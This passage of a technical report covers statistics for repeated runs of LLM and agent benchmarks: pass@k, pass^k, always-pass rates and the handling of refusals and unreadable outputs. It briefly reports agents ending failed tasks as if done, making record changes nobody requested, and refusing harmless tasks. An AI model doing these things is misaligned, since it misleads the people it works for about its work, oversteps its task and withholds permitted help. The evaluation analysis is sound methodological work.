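Chatrath and colleagues report this split for agents that audit hospital records. Each agent searches a patient's file to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Five systems each attempted 148 cases three times. Verdict agreement is the share of cases on which a system returned the same verdict in all three attempts, and the paper divides this share into cases where that verdict was correct and cases where it was incorrect.

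| System | Same verdict all three times | Of which correct | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.4% | 59.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 60.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 48.0% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave consistent verdicts slightly more often than GPT-5.5, but only because it repeated more errors. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict three times, that verdict was wrong in 30% of cases. Across the five systems, about half to two thirds of wrong verdicts were on cases where all three attempts made the same mistake. Repeating the question to check the answer would not have revealed those errors.

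Some of these unanimous cases would not stay unanimous with more than three attempts, so the share of errors that look stable depends partly on the number of attempts. Some of the repeated "errors" may also be correct answers. The reference verdicts came from a vote of three AI systems, and clinicians who reviewed a sample of 70 agreed with 64. Cases where a system repeatedly gives the same "wrong" answer are worth checking for mistakes in the answer key, as the hand-checked maths problems in the previous section showed.

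Mancoridis and Hitzig find some evidence that more consistent models can make more mistakes, though they don't measure agreement between runs. They ask a model to produce something that meets a criterion, then ask the same model whether its output meets it. Across ten models, those that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more medical errors from a physician-validated set (p = 0.036), after allowing for scores on a medical exam benchmark. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict errors on that topic. The result therefore rests on differences between only ten models, and many other things could explain it.

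They also reran 200 of their tests five times, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the majority result for their test. This measure makes a model look more consistent than it is. It can't fall below 60%, because at least three of five yes/no runs must match the majority. The worked example would score 88%, compared with 80% for pairwise agreement.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

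A related approach starts from the errors and asks how many of them come from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run. They call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". For pass/fail results, the error on an item is its failure rate, which splits exactly in two:

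1 − p = (1 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance used throughout this report. In the worked example, the failure rate is 0.34 and the mean variance is 0.10, so error-incoherence is 0.10 ÷ 0.34, or 29%. It is 0% for the steady model and 66% for the coin-flip model.

Higher error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that runs agree less. If the coin-flip model improved from 66% to 90% on every item, its error-incoherence would rise to 90%, while its pairwise agreement would rise from 55% to 82%. The model would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be random.

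Hägele and colleagues use finer measures than pass/fail. On multiple-choice questions, they track which option the model picks, so a model that is always wrong but gives different answers across runs has variance as well as bias. On software repair tasks, they record which automatic checks each attempt passes. They generally collect at least 30 samples per question, enough to make the bias that comes from using few runs negligible.

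In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern. But when the samples for each question were split at the median reasoning length, the longer half still had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. On software tasks, error-incoherence was also higher in attempts with more actions.

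The effect of model size was less clear. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and similar or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The variance on the multiple-choice tests also includes more than run noise as defined here, because each sample used a different random set of solved examples in the prompt.

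## Items passed on every run and items passed on some run

The *always-pass rate* is the share of items that a model passed on every run, and the *ever-pass rate* is the share it passed on at least one run. In the worked example they are 40% and 80%. The difference between them, also 40% here, is the share of mixed items.

The model passed 40% of the items on every run and 80% on at least one run, and both rates lie outside the range of the run scores. The worst run scored 62%, but the model failed 22 of those 62 items on some other run. The best run scored 70%, and the model passed 10 of the 30 items it had missed on another run.

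For the steady model, both rates are 66%. The coin-flip model would be expected to have 12.5% and 99.5% after five runs.

### Why the number of runs matters

Like unanimity, both rates depend on the number of runs. Extra runs can only lower the always-pass rate and raise the ever-pass rate, or leave them unchanged. The next table shows this for the worked example, with each rate averaged over every choice of k runs from the five.

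| Runs counted (k) | Passed on all k | Passed on at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 76% | 20 |
| 3 | 49% | 79% | 30 |
| 4 | 44% | 80% | 36 |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 40 |

A team that ran this model three times would report an always-pass rate of about 49%, and a team that ran it five times would report 40%. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing k might conclude that the second team had a worse model.

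As the number of runs grows, the always-pass rate becomes a very strict standard, falling toward the share of items the model is certain to pass. A model with a 99% chance of passing an item on each run has a 95% chance of passing it on all of 5 runs, but less than a 1% chance of passing it on all of 500. It makes sense to choose k, the number of runs the rate covers, based on how people will use the model, and to make at least that many runs.

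### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Code-generation researchers have long used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over items. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") for customer-service agents. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, again averaged over items. At k = 1, both measures equal the mean.

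Suppose the model passed an item on c of n runs. The estimates for that item are:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of those choices in which every run passed. The second gives one minus the share in which every run failed. If the runs are independent, both estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average.

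For k = 2, the five runs of the worked example form ten pairs:

| Runs passed, out of 5 | Number of items | Pairs with two passes | Pairs with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

pass^2 = (40 × 10 + 20 × 6 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 56%

pass@2 = (40 × 10 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 9 + 10 × 7) ÷ 1,000 = 76%

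When k equals n, there is only one way to choose the runs, and the formulas give the always-pass and ever-pass rates. They can't be used for a k larger than n.

Making more than k runs gives a steadier estimate. Bjarnason and colleagues used their ten runs of each coding agent to estimate both measures at k = 5, with each estimate averaging over the 252 possible sets of five runs for each task.

| Agent | Mean | pass@5 | pass^5 |
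|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

They call pass@5 an optimistic bound and pass^5 a pessimistic one, but neither is really a bound, since pass@10 would be higher and pass^10 lower.

The paper's results section correctly gives 24.9 points as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. Its introduction and conclusion mistakenly give the same number as the largest gap between the best and worst case, but DeepSWE-preview has a gap of 37.4 points between pass@5 and pass^5. The 24.9-point gain came from Devstral-2 on the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0, where the mean was 35.4%, so pass@5 was about 60%. The same model averaged 63.8% with single attempts on nano-agent at that temperature, so changing the scaffold helped it more than four extra attempts did.

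### The link with pairwise agreement

At k = 2, the two measures contain nothing that the mean and the pairwise agreement don't already give. Take any two runs of one item. If both pass, the item counts 1 towards pass@2 and 1 towards pass^2. If only one passes, it counts 1 and 0, and if both fail, it counts 0 and 0. The two counts always add up to the number of passes, and they differ by 1 exactly when the runs disagree. Averaging over all pairs and all items gives two identities:

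pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × mean (0.76 + 0.56 = 2 × 0.66)

pass@2 − pass^2 = pairwise disagreement (0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20)

At k = 3, the gap is 1.5 times the pairwise disagreement. Three results that aren't unanimous always split two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree. In the worked example, 79 − 49 = 30, which is 1.5 × 20. From k = 4, the gap also depends on how the pass rates are spread, because four results can split three to one or two to two.

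The rule for k = 3 is useful because many studies make three runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find the root cause of failures in software made up of many connected services. Two agents, one that queries the incident data in the database language SQL and one built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, each attempted 90 incidents three times. With the mid-tier model GPT-6 Luna, 32% to 36% of the incidents had mixed results, compared with 7% to 8% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Dividing by 1.5 gives the share of incidents on which two runs disagreed, which was 21% to 24% with Luna and about 5% with Sol.

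The stronger model's ever-pass rate was only 2 to 7 points higher than Luna's, but its always-pass rate was roughly four fifths of the incidents, compared with about half for Luna. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably solving incidents that Luna could already solve some of the time.

Bi and colleagues call the ever-pass rate "aptitude" and the mixed share "unreliability". They took the terms from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, but that paper, by Laban and colleagues, defines aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over many samples of a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. For pass/fail results, aptitude is then roughly the share of items the model passes more than a tenth of the time, which doesn't keep growing as runs are added. Three runs are too few for percentiles, so Bi and colleagues used the best and worst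 results instead, and the numbers in the two papers aren't comparable.

Laban and colleagues found that spreading a task over several turns of conversation mainly made models less reliable, but in the root-cause study, letting Luna investigate over many steps mainly raised its aptitude. The share of incidents solved at least once was 10 to 11 points higher for the two agents than for a single call that supplied all the selected evidence, while the share solved on only some runs was similar.

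In this study, Codex with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If incidents pass or fail independently within a run, the share of mixed incidents implies a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points. A discrepancy this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so something may have affected a whole run at once.

### Two wrong ways to calculate pass^5

The correct estimate in the worked example is 40%, but raising the mean to the fifth power instead of using the formula gives 0.66⁵ = 12.5%. This shortcut treats every item as equally hard, as in the coin-flip model, so it doesn't account for the 40 items that the model passed every time. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of their retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas the shortcut would have given 0.61⁸ = 1.9%.

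The 12.5% is the chance that the model passes five *different* items in a row, each drawn at random and attempted once.

The other tempting method is to raise each item's observed pass rate to the fifth power and then average:

(40 × 1 + 20 × 0.8⁵ + 10 × 0.6⁵ + 10 × 0.4⁵) ÷ 100 = 47.4%

This *plug-in* estimate is too high on average, because errors in the pass rates no longer cancel once the rates are raised to a power. Suppose an item's true pass rate is 80%, and the observed rate is equally likely to be 60% or 100%. The fifth powers of the observed rates are 8% and 100%, which average 54%. The correct figure is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For pass@k, the same shortcut gives an estimate that is too low on average, though only slightly in this example (99.5% against 99.97%).

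One of the largest repeated-run studies of agents uses the plug-in estimate. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of the 507 business tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. They report a pass^20 of 17.60% for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. But they also list how many tasks each model passed on all 20 attempts, and Kimi-K3 passed 68, or 13.4%.

Li and colleagues say they chose the plug-in version because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes, so it can't distinguish between weak models on hard tasks. That is a drawback, but the plug-in version's bias is large. For a task with a true pass rate of 95%, the chance of 20 passes in a row is 36%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts averages 52%. A smaller k would have been a better solution. With 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is above zero for every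 task with at least five passes.

The paper's table also seems to mix the two methods. Claude Opus 5's reported pass^20 is 47.53%, which is exactly the share of tasks it passed on every run (241 of 507). The plug-in formula would give a higher number unless almost none of the 160 tasks it passed on only some runs had 17, 18 or 19 passes. If the table does mix methods, it understates Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi-K3, which is 30 points in the table but 34 when counting only tasks passed on every run.

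### Models with similar means and very different reliability

In Thinkingbox-Bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to change records, for example by issuing a refund or moving a hotel booking. Automatic checks then compare the final database with the expected one. The always-pass rates below come from the strict counts.

| Model | Mean | Passed on all 20 | Passed on at least one | Mixed |
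|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% |

The mean scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point, but the number of tasks passed on every run is more than three times as high for Astra. Astra is much closer to the steady model, and Kimi-K3 is closer to the coin-flip model. A company could find out which tasks Astra handles dependably and give it only those, whereas Kimi-K3 would succeed only some of the time on four tasks in five.

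An always-pass rate over 20 attempts is very sensitive to faults outside the model. Li and colleagues count connection errors and other system errors as failures. If such errors affected 1% of attempts at random, 18% of the tasks that a model would otherwise always pass would have at least one failure. The simulated users may also add variation. In an audit of 19,390 of their follow-up messages, two LLM judges flagged 6.3% as containing claims that the user's instructions didn't support. That figure is rough, because human reviewers agreed with the judges much less often on flagged messages than on unflagged ones.

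Some tests show the opposite pattern, in which agents mostly repeat their failures. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models three attempts at each of 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. Agents had to notice when a check on the data had failed, and then stop or change course. Across models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Even the best model by pass@3 failed 63% of the tasks on all three attempts, so retrying would have helped it little. On the 18 tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of the 13 models passed no task on all three attempts, and the most any model passed was two.

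### The trap of a single item

The unbiased estimators work well for an average over many items, but they can give strange results for one item. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 trials of a task. The formula gives a pass^8 of C(8, 8) ÷ C(10, 8) = 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%, which they interpret as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience.

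The 2.2% is the chance that eight trials drawn without replacement from the ten recorded ones are all successes. Only eight of the ten trials succeeded, so an all-success draw must include every one of them. The 2.2% is not the chance that the agent's next eight attempts all succeed. If its true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

The formula is still unbiased, because its errors balance out over repeated experiments. With a true rate of 80%, ten trials can turn out as follows:

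| Successes in 10 trials | Chance of this result | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their chances, is 17%, as it should be. But an experiment on one item gives an estimate near 17% only if it gets nine successes. Over hundreds of items, the high and low estimates cancel out.

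The 17% is also uncertain, because the true success rate may not be 80%. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval for the rate runs from 49% to 94%. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives a range of 0.3% to 63% for pass^8, so ten trials of one task give a very imprecise estimate. The phrase "eight users in a row" is also a problem, because real users make different requests. For them, the relevant figure is the mean success rate across all requests, raised to the eighth power.

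The same problem affects Agarwal and colleagues' own results. They tested a customer-support agent with several simulated personalities, 16 times each. On a task about refund eligibility, the estimated pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50, which they present as a reliability gap that single runs had hidden. But 0.50 corresponds to 15 successes out of 16 and 0.23 to 14, so one extra failure accounts for the whole difference.

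### Thresholds between "some" and "all"

A user may be content with a model that succeeds most of the time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced *G-Pass@k* for this purpose. It is the probability that at least a chosen fraction τ (tau) of k attempts succeed, averaged over items. To get the estimate for one item, round τ × k up to a whole number m, then add up this expression for every number of passes j from m to k:

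C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) ÷ C(n, k)

When τ = 1, all k runs must succeed (j = k), and the result is pass^k. As τ approaches 0, one success is enough, and the result is pass@k. In the worked example with k = 5, the model passed 70% of items on at least three runs, 60% on at least four and 40% on all five.

Liu and colleagues ran various 2024-era models 48 times each on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, and used k = 16. GPT-4o solved 41.9% of the problems on at least half of the attempts, and Mistral Large solved 39.4%. When all 16 attempts had to succeed, Mistral Large was ahead, with 32.9% to GPT-4o's 22.2%. Liu and colleagues measured each model's decline from its "greedy" score, obtained by always taking the most probable token, so part of the decline may come from the switch to sampling. The mean of the 48 runs would have been a better baseline.

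A threshold below 1 has an advantage over the always-pass rate. As k grows, the result settles near the share of items whose true pass rate is above the threshold, while the always-pass rate falls toward the share of items the model is certain to pass. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, however, and an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results could pick one that favours a particular model.

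Liu and colleagues also define mG-Pass@k, which averages the results for all thresholds above one half. Their formula works when k is even, such as the 16 they use. With k = 5, it adds the results for only two thresholds and multiplies the sum by 2/5, so a perfect model would score 80%.

### Confidence intervals for these rates

All the correct estimates in this section are averages of one number per item, so the item-based standard error used for the mean works here as well. For new items like those in the worked example, it gives:

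| Measure | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | 3.8 points | 58.5 to 73.5 |
| pass^2 | 56% | 4.1 points | 47.9 to 64.1 |
| Always-pass rate, 5 runs | 40% | 4.9 points | 30.3 to 49.7 |
| pass@2 | 76% | 3.9 points | 68.3 to 83.7 |
| Ever-pass rate, 5 runs | 80% | 4.0 points | 72.1 to 87.9 |

The always-pass rate is the least precise of these because each item counts as either 0 or 1. The Wilson interval also applies directly to the always-pass and ever-pass rates, since each item has a single yes-or-no result.

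A bootstrap that resamples items and keeps all the runs of each item gives much the same result. Li and colleagues used one for Thinkingbox-Bench, and their interval for Kimi-K3's pass@20 is 91.5% to 96.3%. The 97 tasks in DMAIC-Bench come from only 15 industrial cases, so Peng and colleagues resampled whole cases.

Resampling the runs within each item causes larger errors here than it does for the mean. If an item passed four of its five runs, drawing five runs from it with repeats allowed gives only passes 33% of the time, and the item then counts as always passed. In the worked example, the resampled always-pass rates would centre on 47.4%, the same figure as the plug-in estimate. The interval would have the wrong centre and the wrong width.

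### Guessing and weak checkers

The ever-pass rate counts an item as passed if the model passes it at least once, even by guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 25% chance of passing on each run. Its chance of passing at least once is 76% over five runs and 99.7% over 20. Its chance of passing all five runs is only 0.1%, so guessing hardly affects the always-pass rate.

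Guessing can also matter when there are more than four possible answers. Bi and colleagues calculated the chance that a random pick from the list of system components would count as correct. The median across incidents was 3.45%, and the highest was 16.7%. Three independent random picks would include at least one correct answer about 10% of the time on the median incident and 42% on the easiest one to guess. Real agents don't pick at random, but some of their occasional successes may be lucky guesses between two or three plausible components.

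Test designers can prevent most of this. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has agents rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the output. Every task includes at least one question that an agent can't realistically guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer, and an agent passes only if it answers every question in the task correctly.

A checker that accepts some wrong outputs has a similar effect. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of failures at random in the worked example. The mean would rise by 1.7 points and the always-pass rate by about 1, but the ever-pass rate would rise by 4.5. Over 20 runs, 64% of the items the model can never do would count as passed at least once. If the checker instead accepts the same wrong answer every time, the always-pass rate rises too. A checker that rejects good outputs at random mainly lowers the always-pass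 rate.

Checkers that judge an agent's work by how it looks can have error rates far above 5%. Li and colleagues found that in 85% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had ended the conversation normally, as if the job were done. In 67%, it had also changed some record and received no error from its last tool call. A checker that relied on these signs would have passed most of the failures. Comparing databases is much stricter but can still miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass their test after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

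### Which rate fits which use

Pass@k is the right figure for a user who can easily retry and recognise a good result, with k set to the number of attempts they can make. A user who generates five answers and picks one at random can expect only the mean success rate.

A business couldn't obtain Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.9% by retrying, because the benchmark resets the database before each attempt, while a real company's records would keep the effects of failed attempts. In 43% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had made changes that the task didn't call for. A second attempt would have to start by finding and undoing those changes.

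Developers also use the ever-pass rate to judge whether a model has enough successes for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts and so needs at least a few to start from. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way, using their checks' verdicts as the reward, and its mean on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

For work that has to succeed every time, pass^k is the right figure, with k set to the number of times the request will recur over the period that matters. If a payroll agent runs the same procedure once a month, pass^12 is the chance that it makes no mistakes in a year, provided neither the agent nor the procedure changes. The always-pass rate also suits the regression suites mentioned earlier, because a failure on an item that the old version passed ten times out of ten is stronger evidence of a regression than a failure on one it passed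 six times out of ten.

Even a pass^12 of 95% may be unacceptable if the remaining 5% includes paying the wrong people (see "How bad the worst output is").

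## Outputs that cannot be scored

Every output in the worked example has been either a pass or a fail. Real runs also produce outputs that are neither, because the model never finished, declined the task, or wrote an answer that the scorer couldn't find. Much evaluation software records all of these as 0, the same as a wrong answer. How the evaluator treats them can change the score by more than the variation between runs does.

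### Whose failure it was

A *format failure* is an output from which the scorer cannot extract an answer. Four other problems often look the same in the results, so it helps to separate them from format failures.

| What happened | Usual source | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Format failure: the output is complete but has no readable answer | The model or the extraction software | Check the extractor, then count as wrong |
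| Refusal | The model or the provider's safety filter | Count as wrong if the task is harmless |
| Truncated output: the model reached the length limit | The model, given the evaluator's limit | Count as wrong and state the limit |
| Timeout: an agent ran out of time | The model, the time limit or a slow machine | Score whatever the agent left behind |
| Infrastructure error: the network, provider or test environment failed | The test | Run again, whatever the result |

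The score alone rarely shows which of these occurred. In a simulated supply chain, *MANGO Arena* (2026) found that 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model had failed, along with 8 calls to a model called Luna. The software treated each failed call as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation. Luna's failures were a problem with the test, and they disappeared once the software respected a limit of 20 requests per minute. DeepSeek still had seven failures in a second round, and these were mostly a problem with the model. Each used exactly 12,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The paper recommends reporting how often an agent "never decided" as a separate number.

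Any attempt that hits an infrastructure error should be rerun, even if it passed. Rerunning only the failures would inflate the score, like the selective retries described earlier. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted a rerun rule after counting 30 lost connections as failures. Later, a vision service went offline, and the scorer marked the agent as failing even though it had reported the outage. The researchers now treat any episode with such an error as inconclusive, whatever its outcome.

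Timeouts are harder to assign, because computing resources affect how far an agent gets. To set the limits for version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Timeouts and errors fell, and most of the remaining errors were refusals or outputs that exceeded the token limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) graded whatever agents had left behind when time ran out, and 11.8% of those attempts still passed.

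Refusals count against a product because its users will get them too. *ORBIT-Q* (2026), which tests agents on quantum programming, puts refusals of harmless tasks in their own category. It treats safety classifiers as part of the system being tested.

As with other exclusions, the evaluator should decide in advance how to assign causes. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) checks for causes in a set order, starting with infrastructure faults, such as a provider stalling for more than 90 seconds. It excludes these faults. If an agent crashes partway through a task and nothing else went wrong, the crash counts as the agent's failure.

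Reports should state how many attempts were excluded, because the number can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out about 27% of its attempts as infrastructure errors before analysing the rest. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) instead kept every error in the denominator and listed them all. Five items hit the test's own time limit at every effort setting, and in a grid of 1s and 0s they would look like tasks the model can never do.

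### Three scores from the same outputs

Suppose 25 of the 170 failed outputs in the worked example were unreadable.

| Treatment of the 25 outputs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 330 ÷ 500 | 66.0% |
| Drop them | 330 ÷ 475 | 69.5% |
| Count them all as right | 355 ÷ 500 | 71.0% |

The first and last scores are bounds. If every output could be read, the score would lie between 66.0% and 71.0%. These bounds account only for the unreadable outputs, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. The second model in the earlier example averaged 73%, so if all its outputs were readable, its lead could be anywhere from 2 to 7 points.

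The *format-failure rate* here is 25 ÷ 500, or 5%. A report that gives this rate beside the score lets readers convert between the first two treatments:

score with unreadable outputs counted as wrong = share readable × accuracy on readable outputs = 0.95 × 69.5% = 66.0%

Dropping unscorable outputs gives a fair estimate only if they would have been right as often as the others, which is often doubtful. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus used up its reasoning budget on 14% of runs and was then forced to answer. It was right on 56.4% of those runs and 78.4% of the rest, or about 75% overall. Dropping the exhausted runs would raise its accuracy to 78.4%, and counting them as wrong would lower it to about 67%. The study dropped overlong outputs from other models but kept Qwen's forced answers, so its comparison on valid outputs puts Qwen at a disadvantage.

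Format failures also tend to increase on harder tests. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern-matching software failed to find an answer in a model's output. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rate was 5.2% on the easy part of the science test ARC and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the rate was at most 3.6% on any of the six multiple-choice tests.

The choice of denominator can reverse a result. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 on chess problems from Lichess, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step. The scores below are calculated from the paper's failure counts, with every attempt that scored above zero counted as correct.

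| 200 attempts with each prompt | Plain | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67 | 62 |
| Wrong | 84 | 41 |
| Reached the output limit | 49 | 97 |
| Score on all attempts | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Score on finished attempts | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse across all attempts. It appears to be 16 points better if we count only finished attempts, but those were probably on easier problems.

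### When each denominator is right

All attempts should stay in the denominator when measuring how well a system will work in use. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) says that in deployment, "a format failure is a failure." The paper tests models that judge other models' answers, and argues that much of the unreadable output reflects poor judgement as well as poor formatting. It also reports accuracy on readable outputs, but warns that this scores methods with more format failures on a smaller and probably easier set.

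Valid outputs are a better denominator than all outputs for narrower questions, such as which wrong answers a model tends to choose. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports both the share of valid outputs and a strict accuracy that counts invalid ones as wrong. It excludes one run from its analysis of confusions because only 57.7% of that run's outputs were valid. The next-lowest rate was 94.8%, so any cutoff between the two would have excluded only that run.

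When very few responses are unreadable, excluding them hardly affects the score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excluded only 71 unreadable responses out of 102,048, so including them would have changed the overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

The rate of invalid responses can also depend on the answer format, which evaluators choose. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model gave invalid responses in 14.0% of cases on one data set when asked for codes and 8.2% when asked for labels. On another data set, the rates were 6.5% for codes and 8.3% for labels. A Qwen model gave almost no invalid responses in either format.

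### How exclusion distorts figures from several runs

The more times an item is run, the more likely it is that a format failure will remove it. Suppose the 25 unreadable outputs in the worked example fell on 25 different items: 15 that the model passed four times, 5 that it passed three times and 5 that it passed twice. The evaluator could count the unreadable outputs as wrong, drop only those outputs, or keep only the 75 items with readable outputs in every run.

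| | Counted as wrong | Outputs dropped | Only fully readable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.0% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
| Always-pass rate | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Ever-pass rate | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| Mixed items | 40% | 25% | 20% |

Keeping only fully readable items barely changes the mean but raises the always-pass rate by 13 points, because all 25 removed items were mixed. Dropping only the unreadable outputs has a similar effect, because 15 items with four passes and one unreadable output then count as four passes out of four.

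The result would differ if all 25 unreadable outputs came from five items that the model never passed. Keeping only fully readable items would then raise the mean to 69.5% and the always-pass rate to just 42%. The overall format-failure rate is 5% in both cases, so the report should also show how the failures are spread across items.

For an always-pass rate, the safest rule is to count an unreadable output as a failure and also report the upper bound. In the first case, the lower bound is 40% and the upper bound is 55%.

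### Four rules in use

Chatrath and colleagues count missing or unreadable verdicts as wrong when they calculate accuracy on hospital records. For pass^k, however, they keep only the cases with a gradeable verdict in every attempt, because they consider the measure undefined for the others. Counting a missing verdict as a failure would define pass^k for every case. The exclusion rule did not affect their published repeated-run results, because they reran trials lost to the test environment and all 148 cases were complete. Applying the same rule to a system with frequent format failures could cause the distortion described above.

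*InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, retries certain failures and counts whatever is still invalid as a failure. That keeps the denominator complete, but some of the retries hide model behaviour. On one benchmark, a block by the provider's safety filter triggers up to ten retries, just as a lost connection does. If the filter blocked each attempt at random with a probability of 50%, a user who asked once would be blocked half the time, but only 1 request in 2,048 would fail all 11 attempts. The reported "refusal rate" combines requests that are still blocked with technical failures, so readers can't tell how many were refusals.

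In its tests of causal reasoning, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) counts a missing answer as a failure wherever the score has a worst possible value. Numerical error has no upper limit, so any penalty for a missing answer would be arbitrary. The paper therefore calculates numerical error from valid answers only and reports how many there were. Readers need that count to interpret the results. On the harder exam, GLM 5.3 came first overall with valid numerical answers to about 83 of 93 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra answered all 93 and came fourth. Most of GLM's missing answers appear to be cases where it wrongly declined to give an estimate, which lower its pass rate but do not affect its numerical error.

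The same study marks results affected by provider safety refusals. It also removed candidate questions from the harder exam if they triggered a refusal in a single screening pass with Claude Fable 5.1. This makes the exam a better test of causal reasoning but means it no longer measures how often that model would refuse such questions.

In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked models to rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas. They discarded invalid rankings and asked again, and their results table counts only valid runs. A values questionnaire has no wrong answers, so an invalid ranking can't sensibly score 0. Repeating the question is reasonable, but the number of discarded rankings matters because a model's frequent refusals to rank the options can be informative too.

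Retrying until an output is readable has much the same effect as dropping the unreadable ones. If the observed rates in the first case above were the true rates, retrying would give an average score of about 70%. The finished grid would have no gaps, so readers could detect the retries only from a count of discarded outputs.

### When the extractor changes the score

Many scorers find answers with a *regular expression*, a search pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. A model that puts its answer in bold or in a box may fail the pattern. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares three ways of scoring answers to MMLU questions:

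| Model | Regular expression | LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Gemma scored a point higher than Qwen under the regular expression but 5 points lower under the human check. Matching rules can distort scores far more than that. In an audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a model that scored 0.3% when its answers had to match exactly and 80.0% under a looser rule that matched prefixes.

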